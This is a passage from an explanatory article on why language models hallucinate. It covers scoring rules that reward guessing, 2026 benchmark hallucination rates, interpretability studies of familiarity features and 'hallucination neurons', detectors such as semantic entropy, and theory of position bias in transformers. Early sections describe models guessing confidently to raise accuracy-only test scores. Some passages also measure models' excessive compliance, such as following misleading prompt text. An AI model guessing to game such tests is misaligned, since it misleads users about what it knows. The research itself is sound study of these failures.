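A model that is 70 percent sure should therefore answer at the lower threshold and decline at the higher one. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, so that one model can do best at every threshold, and that developers should build the rule into the tests they already care about. They think one more specialized hallucination test would have little effect if hundreds of other tests still rewarded guessing.

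OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24 percent of the questions, wrong on 75 percent and declined 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22 percent, wrong on 26 percent and declined 52 percent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Both would do worse than a model that declined every question, which would score 0, though neither was tested under that rule.

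On this account, "guess" describes an invented birthday better than "hallucination", which implies a false perception. The model is like a student who cannot remember a date and writes down a plausible one because a blank earns nothing. Guessing would also explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, since a guesser has no reason to repeat the same answer. Some people prefer the psychiatric term "confabulation", which describes patients who fill gaps in memory without realizing it. Which word fits better depends partly on whether the network has any internal signal that the answer is missing.

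### Training on facts the model has not stored

The content of later training can also encourage guessing, however answers are scored. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often questions with sample answers. If those answers include facts the model has not stored, fine-tuning trains the model to state facts it lacks.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by varying how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples more slowly than examples that matched facts it had already stored. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucinations can decrease at first and then increase as fine-tuning continues. The increase may come later because the model takes longer to learn the unfamiliar examples, which suggests stopping before it has absorbed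 the new facts.

Zucchet and colleagues saw recall collapse when they introduced new people. This is related evidence but not a replication, because a network can lose old facts without any change in how likely it is to guess.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, and the models had to answer without searching the web. The headline figure is the "hallucination rate", which bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a news report in Russian, defines precisely:

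hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

The calculation leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. On SimpleQA, the rate would be 99 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and 33 percent for its gpt-5-thinking-mini, both from 2025.

Rates vary widely among the leading models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only one model had more factual knowledge than GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test, so a model with a high rate can still have extensive factual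 knowledge.

The benchmark also has a combined score, which Artificial Analysis says penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. A score of zero means that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones, so this is Kalai and colleagues' rule at *t* = 0.5, multiplied by 100. This score and the hallucination rate are enough to estimate how often Claude Opus 5.5 was right and to see how the October ranking would change with the penalty.

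| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 29 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first on accuracy alone, Carbon at *t* = 0.5 and Argon at *t* = 0.9. The last column only recalculates the October results, and a model prompted with the steeper penalty might have declined more often. Still, it is hard to call any of the three the most reliable without deciding how heavily to penalize a wrong answer.

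A model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question, so a low rate is not enough by itself to judge a model. On one version of the company's list, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. OpenAI argued in 2025 that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. For example, a model that can't understand Māori can decline a question in that language, while one with some ability in Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

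### Has different scoring reduced errors?

The proof that guessing raises a model's expected score on an accuracy-only test is simple and hard to dispute. The claim that such tests make hallucinations persist is less certain. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but push developers toward models that guess. The paper supports this with a survey of benchmarks and an argument about incentives. A more direct test would train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and compare the errors.

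Another objection is that hallucinations may be inevitable however answers are scored. Theoretical work cited by Kalai and colleagues shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. They reply that a model can always abstain. That is correct, but their example of a database with a calculator avoids errors by answering very little, so it does not show that a broadly useful assistant could do the same. They also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, since a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant.

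Giving a model search does not remove the incentive to guess either. A model that can look things up will have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but when a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that scores only accuracy still rewards guessing over declining to answer.

Some scoreboards have changed since the paper appeared. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10 percent of the company's main index, and avoiding hallucination another 5 percent. These weights are enough to penalize wild guesses on that benchmark. If a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, answering one more raises the index only if the answer has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. In a separate index, Artificial Analysis adds an option to decline to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam,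 one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. The main index still scores a selection of the exam's questions as right or wrong.

Recent results do not settle whether such changes work. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In March 2026, Grok 4.20 set a record with a hallucination rate of 22 percent, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported, and by the end of September Argon had reached the single digits. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed part of that model's gain on the main index to fewer hallucinations. This shows that the scoring rewarded the improvement, but not that it caused it. Older rates are also an unreliable baseline because the company replaced or revised many of the questions in October.

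OpenAI's models moved the other way on the revised test, rising from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. At a weight of 5 percent, that rise would lower the main index score by about 0.45 points. GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 5 points higher than its predecessor. Kalai and colleagues expected this kind of outcome if only a small part of a scoreboard penalizes guessing.

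## How a network signals that it does not know

Researchers have found a signal inside several models that helps the models decline to answer when they lack the information. But the signal responds mainly to whether a name is familiar, and a model can store a lot about a person without storing the fact the user wants.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's feedforward layers using 30 million features, units that are usually inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced which features raised or lowered the probability of a response, then checked the result by changing those features in Haiku itself.

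In one example, researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. Haiku's reply was an apology that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. In the trace, features related to sports pushed toward naming a sport, while features that respond to any exchange between a user and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features, which pushed toward an apology. The unfamiliar name activated "unknown name" features, which strengthened the push to apologize.

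When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball". On this account, an assistant declines by default and answers when something familiar overrides the default. The default seems to come from later training. Without the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as a model trained only to predict text might.

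Lindsey and colleagues then boosted the "known answer" and "known entity" features during the Batkin question. Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of naming the sport.

The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the Anthropic study. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku decline. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though Haiku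 lacked the fact. "Confabulation" describes this error better than "guess", because the signal that should have stopped the answer did not respond to the missing fact.

These case studies don't show how often the mechanism fails. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The team also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and boosting the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

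### Michael Jordan and "Michael Joordan"

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in three smaller models: two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the smallest model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that worked across all four categories were mostly in the middle layers.

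To test whether the features affect behavior, the researchers added the "unknown" feature to the smallest model's internal representation while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer almost all of them. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could add this feature to the representation, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

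Adding the "unknown" feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, while adding the "known" feature made it invent details about a nonexistent one. The additions were about twice as large as the whole representation they were added to, so they show what the features can do at very high strength but not how much they usually matter. Removing the "unknown" feature gives better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

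The "unknown" feature may also interfere with recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and adding the feature reduced their attention to the name. The model's answers about its own knowledge were less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it tended toward "yes" even for unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in an older Gemma model, that was active just before wrong answers. It also responded to phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". They tested this feature only as a predictor of errors, and its AUROC was 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

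### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons (single units in a feedforward layer) that distinguish true answers from false ones in six models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. They asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model produced the answer, then used a simple classifier to pick out the most useful neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000.

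Using these neurons, the classifier correctly judged 70 to 84 percent of new trivia answers, compared with 56 to 68 percent using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, it reached 96.7 percent for the largest Llama model but only 43.1 percent for the smallest, which is worse than chance.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. They measured four kinds of excessive compliance rather than trivia errors: accepting a false premise, following misleading text in the prompt, abandoning a right answer when the user objects, and obeying a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit increase in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. They argue that the neurons promote giving the user an answer,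 even an untrue one. This would fit with the incentive to guess, but the neurons were already predictive in the base models, which developers had not yet trained as assistants.

Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough and that keeping the model helpful remains a challenge. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and suppressed the nine neurons they found. Accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Their scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the fall might reflect more refusals, more false answers or both.

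They also doubt that the method finds one special set of neurons. Of the 22 neurons they identified in that model across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected. Repeating the search on resampled data often selected different neurons. The classifier seems to select a few neurons from large groups that carry much the same information.

The neurons may also differ by subject. For *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains and tested each one in the other five. The average AUROC was 0.78 within a domain but 0.56 across domains. However, they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including errors in judging the tone of financial news or finding security flaws in code. Their result shows that one detector does not catch every kind of mistake, but it is weaker evidence on whether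 invented facts share a common pattern of neuron activity.

### Suppressing ten concepts

The neurons were found using questions about stored facts. *From Noise to Narrative*, a 2025 paper by Suresh, Joseph and colleagues at the Montreal institute Mila, examines summaries, where the facts are in the prompt. Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google model, summarized 1,006 articles, and a separate model rated each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from the features, or "concepts," that each article activated in Gemma before it started writing. The features in layer 11 explained 27 percent of the variation in the ratings.

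Suresh and colleagues set the ten most predictive of the layer's 16,384 concepts to zero and had the model write the summaries again. Among the 252 summaries with the worst ratings, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores that start near the maximum have little room to rise, so almost any change to the text might lower their average. The researchers do not report the effect of suppressing ten random concepts, or the results for the other three-quarters of the summaries.

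The ratings also measure faithfulness but not completeness. One original summary invented a completion date for a review of care for older people in Wales. With suppression, the summary dropped the date but said little beyond the article's topic. In another case, suppression replaced a vague moral about staying positive with specific details of a boy's illness. The examples therefore do not show whether the intervention causes more missed details overall.

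Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them* describes the method as ready for deployment, but the paper says it remains to be seen how the findings apply to the largest models. An average rating of 0.72 also means that many of the worst summaries were still unfaithful.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

All of these methods need access to the inside of the network, whereas semantic entropy needs only its answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change when the model runs again. Their method samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which a second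 language model can judge.

Suppose a model with no source to consult answers a question about the location of the 2024 Olympic surfing five times:

- Tahiti.
- The surfing took place in Tahiti.
- Tahiti hosted the surfing.
- Biarritz.
- Hossegor.

The three Tahiti answers form one group, with a share of 0.6, and the other two form groups of 0.2 each. In the simplest version of the method, which only counts answers, the entropy is

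−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats.

The entropy would be zero if all five answers had meant the same thing, and ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, if each had meant something different. A method that compared only the wording would also give 1.61 nats here. A user or program can set a threshold and withhold answers to questions whose entropy exceeds it.

The grouping can separate answers that are consistent with each other. If one of the Tahiti answers named the village of Teahupo'o, it would imply "Tahiti" but not be implied by it, so it would form its own group and raise the entropy to 1.33 nats. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar false alarm, in which some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

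A more serious limit is that the method cannot detect a consistent error. Five answers of "Biarritz" would have an entropy of zero. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, which would have the highest possible entropy for three answers, but a model that had learned one wrong date from its training data would seem certain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.79. A version that ignored meaning and a classifier trained on the network's internal states both reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.70.

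### Detectors in 2026

Semantic entropy has done much worse in recent comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts, answers and scoring. The table gives the range of AUROC across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

| Detector | What it measures | Question answering | Answers based on retrieved documents | News summaries |
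|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement among five answers | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is | 0.62–0.68 | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| SAPLMA | Internal states, using labeled examples | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |
| MIND | Internal states, without labeled examples | 0.75–0.78 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |

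The low scores for semantic entropy show that the lead it had in 2024 does not hold everywhere. They do not refute the 2024 result, because Li and colleagues used different models, half as many answers per question, and a broader mix of tasks that included multiple choice. Sampling several answers also takes more computation than perplexity, which needs only one answer and scored higher on question answering with all four models.

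SAPLMA had an advantage because it trained on examples from the same dataset as the test. According to The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math*, such classifiers dropped close to chance on new datasets in tests at Sapienza University of Rome. The Sapienza team's method needs no training. It compares two quantities from successive prediction steps that should be equal in theory, and treats a large gap as a warning. On one Mistral model it averaged 0.77, versus 0.66 for trained classifiers. It works best on the exact words of an answer, since punctuation and sentence openings can cause false alarms.

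Other new methods also reportedly beat semantic entropy. *BEACON* (2026) combines it with 30 other measurements and reports 0.82 in its best run, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a detector that needs only one answer and outperformed semantic entropy in 72 percent of 80 experiments. Both results come from the detectors' own developers. The shared tests in *OpenHalDet* give a fairer comparison of the methods they include.

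### Predicting an error and preventing it

A detector can work well without measuring the cause of errors. Semantic entropy describes a set of answers, so it does not identify a part of the network that could be switched off to prevent errors. A program can use it to block an answer, but that does not change how the network produced the answer. A classifier that reads internal states can likewise detect a by-product of the error, such as the network's response to an unusual name.

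Changing a signal and observing the output is a stronger test, especially when the result is compared with that of random changes. Ferrando and colleagues used ten random features, added at the same strength, as their comparison. Cavus and colleagues found that their neurons had a small effect that random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce. The evidence that networks use a familiarity signal when they decline to answer is therefore fairly good, at least in small models. There is much less evidence that anyone can reduce hallucination in general without affecting correct answers.

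### When the evidence is in the prompt

The familiarity of a name is a poor guide to whether a model has used its prompt. If a user supplied a document saying that Michael Batkin plays chess, the name would still be unfamiliar, but the model should answer. If the document contained a new fact about Michael Jordan, the name would be familiar whether or not the model used that fact. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on such documents.

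Semantic entropy has a similar gap. In their main tests, Farquhar and colleagues gave the models no passages to consult, even when the questions came from datasets that include them. In the Olympic example from the start, a model that answered "Paris" all five times would have an entropy of zero even though it left out Tahiti.

Suppressing hallucination neurons could even make this problem worse. Gao and colleagues gave models passages with false information and counted answers that followed them as excessive compliance. Those answers were correct if judged by faithfulness to the source, just as "Mars" would be for a document that places the Olympics there. Suppressing the neurons may therefore make a model less likely to accept a false document but also less likely to use a true one that contradicts its weights.

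Detectors that read internal states catch some unsupported statements in answers based on retrieved documents, as the scores for SAPLMA and MIND show, but they do worse on news summaries. Suresh and colleagues' concept detector, retrained for each task, scored up to 0.71 on trivia but no more than 0.54 on questions about a passage in the prompt. Comparing the wording of several answers scored 0.66 on those passage questions.

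Even a perfect detector of unsupported statements would not find every missed detail. None of these experiments took a passage that a model can use when it appears alone, placed it in a long prompt, and checked whether a signal changed. Such a change could indicate that the network had failed to use the evidence.

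## Why position affects what reaches the answer

A causal mask gives late tokens fewer routes to the answer than early ones, and in a simplified network this alone makes them matter less. This could cause a model to miss details that come late in the prompt, as the popular explanation of hallucination claims. But other parts of the network favor late tokens, and training can shift the balance.

Most of the theory is about how much a token influences the output, which is separate from whether the output is accurate. A token with a lot of influence may make the answer wrong, and even a little influence may be enough to make it right.

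### Four tokens and two layers

In a simplified network whose attention ignores content, each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and every token before it, so token *i* gives each of them a weight of 1/*i*. In a four-token prompt, token 1 attends only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to token 1 and half to itself, and token 4 gives a quarter to each token. The network produces its answer from the last position.

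After one layer, every token makes up a quarter of what is at the last position, so position has no effect yet. In the second layer, the last position averages four mixtures instead of four original tokens. Token 1 is in all four mixtures, while token 4 is in only one. Token 1 makes up all of the mixture at position 1, half of the one at position 2, a third at position 3 and a quarter at position 4. Its share of the last position after two layers is therefore

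1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 0.521.

The same sum without its first term gives 0.271 for token 2. Token 3 gets 0.146, and token 4 gets 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.063. Because this network only takes averages, a token's share equals its influence.

Later tokens have less influence here, whatever they mean, because they have fewer routes through the network to the last position. With two layers, token 1 can reach the last position in four ways, through position 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the middle step. Token 2 has three routes, token 3 has two and token 4 has one. With ten layers, the numbers are 220, 55, 10 and 1.

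### What residual connections restore

Real networks also have residual connections. Suppose the residual connection and attention each supply half of a layer's output. For token 4, the residual half comes entirely from token 4 itself, as does a quarter of the attention half, so its share is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 per layer. After two layers its influence is (5/8)², or 0.391, the highest of the four tokens.

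The recovery depends on how many layers there are and how much attention contributes to each. The same arithmetic gives these influences on the last position:

| Layers | Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
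| 10 | 50% | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

Ten layers of equal mixing again remove almost all of the last token's influence. But if attention supplies only a tenth of each layer's output, ten layers produce nearly the same result as two layers of equal mixing.

However, only the last token recovers. In both rows where token 4 has the most influence, token 3 has the least. The last detail in a prompt is rarely the last token, since a question or an instruction usually follows it, as the question follows "Tahiti" in the Olympic example. If models use details near the end of a prompt well, something must favor recent tokens in general and not just the last one.

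### Collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved what happens when attention layers pile up without residual connections. They assume that the matrices that produce queries and keys stay below a fixed size, and that the accumulated effect of the value matrices does too. As the number of layers grows, the share of every position's content that comes from token 1 then approaches 100 percent. Without positional encodings, the share of any later token *j* is at most

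*c* (1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)ᵗ,

where *t* grows with the number of layers, *c* is a constant below 1, and no permitted attention weight ever falls below *ε*. The limit shrinks faster for later tokens.

The result depends on softmax, which never produces a weight of exactly zero. Every position therefore gives at least a little weight to token 1, even when that token is irrelevant. Token 1 can draw only on itself, and its small contributions to later positions add up layer after layer.

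This offers an explanation for attention sinks, positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, typically at the very start of a text. Wu and colleagues point to experiments by Gu and colleagues in which each token could attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The sink still formed on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token of each window. When every position could attend to a block of opening tokens, all the tokens in that block became sinks. The theorem has a version for each case, and in both, influence collapses onto the tokens that became sinks. Replacing softmax with a function that can return zero weakened the sinks. However, sinks are defined by attention weights, which are not the same as influence.

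Positional encodings can slow the collapse. One kind, called ALiBi, subtracts an amount *m* from the attention score for each token of distance. Within a single layer, attention then falls off exponentially toward the start of the prompt. Across *t* + 1 layers, a token *x* places before the end has an influence roughly proportional to

C(*t* + *x*, *x*) × e⁻ᵐˣ.

The first factor is the number of routes, which grows with distance, and the second is the penalty for distance. Their product peaks at about *x* = *t*/(eᵐ − 1). With eleven layers, the peak is about 8 tokens from the end when *m* = 0.8, the value in the researchers' experiments, and about 95 when *m* = 0.1. More layers move the peak toward the start of the prompt, and a steeper penalty moves it toward the end. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, has a similar but weaker effect.

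In many trained networks, the start and end of the input both have high influence. Neither result matches this pattern, because a collapse leaves influence only at the start and the formula for ALiBi gives a single hump.

### Three forces in trained networks

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) close much of that gap by adding the residual connection back. They treat each layer as a mixture, with a share *λ* for attention and 1 − *λ* for the residual connection, and measure *λ* separately in every layer of a trained network. For instance, if the residual connection carries numbers with a total size of 10 and attention adds an unrelated change of size 2, their formula gives attention a share of about 11 percent.

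They identify three forces on influence:

- The causal mask pushes influence toward the start of the prompt, and each additional layer pushes it further.
- The residual connection pushes influence toward the end, more strongly when *λ* is small.
- A positional encoding that favors recent tokens also pushes influence toward the end.

The proofs assume that attention from later positions is never skewed more toward the start than attention from earlier positions. The researchers found negligible violations in the ALiBi models they checked. In the RoPE models, violations were small and occurred in 0.42 percent of comparisons.

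For networks of unlimited depth, the outcome depends on the sum of *λ* over all the layers. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum stays finite, but if it grows without limit, all influence collapses onto token 1, as in the earlier theorem. A residual connection therefore doesn't always prevent collapse, since any constant share for attention eventually causes it. The table of four tokens shows the same dependence on a small scale. The rows for two layers at 50 percent and ten layers at 10 percent look alike, and in both the shares add up to 1. In the row that nearly collapses, they add up to 5.

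To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared its predictions with measured influence in ten models, with 3 billion to 176 billion weights, on three collections of text, making 30 comparisons. Every prompt was 256 tokens long. They measured each token's influence by calculating how much a tiny change to its embedding would alter the probability of the predicted next token. They scored each prediction by how far, on average, the predicted influence would have to move along the prompt to match the measurement, as a fraction of the prompt's length.

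With attention alone, the average error was 0.62. Giving attention a fixed share of one half reduced the error only to 0.60, but using the measured shares reduced it to 0.09, or about 23 tokens out of 256. For the five ALiBi models, the calculation used only the mask, the penalty for distance and the measured shares, with no information about the words in the prompt. The fit for these models is good evidence that a U-shaped influence profile can arise without content. The calculation for the RoPE models used the average contribution that attention made to each layer, so it includes more of what those models had learned.

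Measuring influence by replacing embeddings with zeros, which is cruder but more direct, gave an average error of 0.10. The two measures of influence differed by 0.06, so zero error was unlikely. Longer prompts, of 2,048 tokens, gave errors between 0.04 and 0.16.

In the most convincing test, the researchers multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models, after predicting how this would shift influence at each end of the prompt. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. In BLOOM with 7.1 billion weights, they predicted that weaker attention would reduce the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 1.21 percentage points, and it fell by 0.74. The measured shifts were generally smaller than predicted, probably because later layers responded to the change, while the calculation held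 them fixed.

None of this shows that a model answers questions better when the evidence is near either end. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy for future work.

### A U-shape before any training

If the architecture causes the U-shape, it should appear in an untrained network. Chowdhury (2026) tests this in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, starting from the same 1/*i* weights as the four-token example. Those weights suit an untrained network because its queries and keys are random, so no token has a systematic advantage.

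For a long prompt, let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length. Without residual connections, the density of influence after *H* layers is

(ln 1/*x*)ᴴ⁻¹ / (*H* − 1)!

With one layer this equals 1 everywhere. With two it is ln(1/*x*), which is 2.30 a tenth of the way into the prompt, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 nine-tenths of the way. Adding a residual connection, with a share α for attention, gives

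(1 − α)ᴴ at the last token, plus Σ C(*H*, *r*) αʳ (1 − α)ᴴ⁻ʳ (ln 1/*x*)ʳ⁻¹ / (*r* − 1)!

summed over *r* from 1 to *H*. Each term covers the routes that pass through attention in *r* of the layers and skip it in the rest. The separate part at the last token comes from the one route that skips attention every time.

Chowdhury then assigned random weights to Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer network, and measured the influence of 2,048 tokens. The formula ranked the positions in almost the same order as the measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE, the network's positional encoding, made almost no difference. Two sizes of GPT-2, which use a different positional encoding, also had the U-shape before training. A U-shaped influence profile can therefore exist even in a network that cannot answer any questions.

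The fully trained Qwen2 still showed this shape. The most influential positions had roughly 100 times the influence of the least influential ones at the start of training, and roughly 1,000 times after it. Training also spread the peak at the last token over the final 10 to 15 percent of the prompt and added narrow spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents, the spikes appeared at the joins, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to a change of subject.

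Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the U-shape that the architecture imposes. The measurements support a weaker claim, that the U-shape exists both before and after training. Training might have produced a U-shape even if the network had started flat, and the tenfold increase in the ratio suggests that training did more than preserve the original shape.

### Where the two theories disagree

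Chowdhury and the Herasimchyk team agree on the basic mechanism but disagree about how much of the U-shape in a trained model comes from the architecture.

Chowdhury calls the rival theory "partially circular" because it takes the shares of attention from trained networks and then attributes the resulting shape to architecture. This criticism addressed an earlier version of the paper. The current version calculates the shares from the sizes of the numbers inside the network, not from the influence profiles they help to predict, so the good fit is not circular. But Chowdhury is right that training still partly determines the shares, which makes an untrained network a cleaner test of the effect of architecture.

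Herasimchyk and colleagues respond that Chowdhury's formula is a special case of theirs, with uniform attention and the same share in every layer. For a long prompt, Chowdhury's formula gives a curve that falls steadily from the start, then spikes at the last token alone. The trained models they measured have a broader rise toward the end. This difference matters for missed details because a spike at a final question mark doesn't help the sentence before it reach the answer.

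The two theories also differ over positional encodings. Chowdhury considers RoPE irrelevant because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random. This argument holds for an untrained network, but not once training has given the queries and keys a direction. The two theories are therefore compatible if Chowdhury's describes a network before training and the other describes it afterwards.

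### Over-squashing and inputs that become indistinguishable

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the same routes using ideas from research on graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected points. When many messages have to pass through a bottleneck, each one loses detail. Researchers call this over-squashing. In a language model, the bottleneck is the last position, where everything in the prompt has to fit into one list of numbers.

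Researchers have derived an upper limit on how much each input token can influence the output. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each route from the token to the output, then add up the results for all routes. Early tokens have many more routes than later ones, so their information has more chances to reach the output. The derivation treats attention weights as if they did not depend on the input and replaces a normalizing step with constants.

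A low upper limit shows that a token's influence must be small, but a token with a high limit may also have little influence. The last token has only one route that stays at the same position throughout, but its limit need not be low, because the residual connection adds 1 to the weight of every step along that route. Barbero and colleagues themselves think models learn to favor recent tokens during training, because nearby words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one.

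Their other theorem is about two prompts that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. If the effect of the positional encoding fades with distance, the final representations of the two prompts get closer and closer as the prompts grow. For example, suppose a network only takes averages, and a prompt is a 0 followed by ones. With 10 ones the average is 0.909, and with 11 it is 0.917. With 100 and 101 ones, the averages are 0.9901 and 0.9902. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format in which values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so the last two averages round to the same number, and the network must treat the two prompts identically from then on.

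In Gemma 7B, the difference between the representations of such pairs approached the limit of numerical precision at around 50 repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

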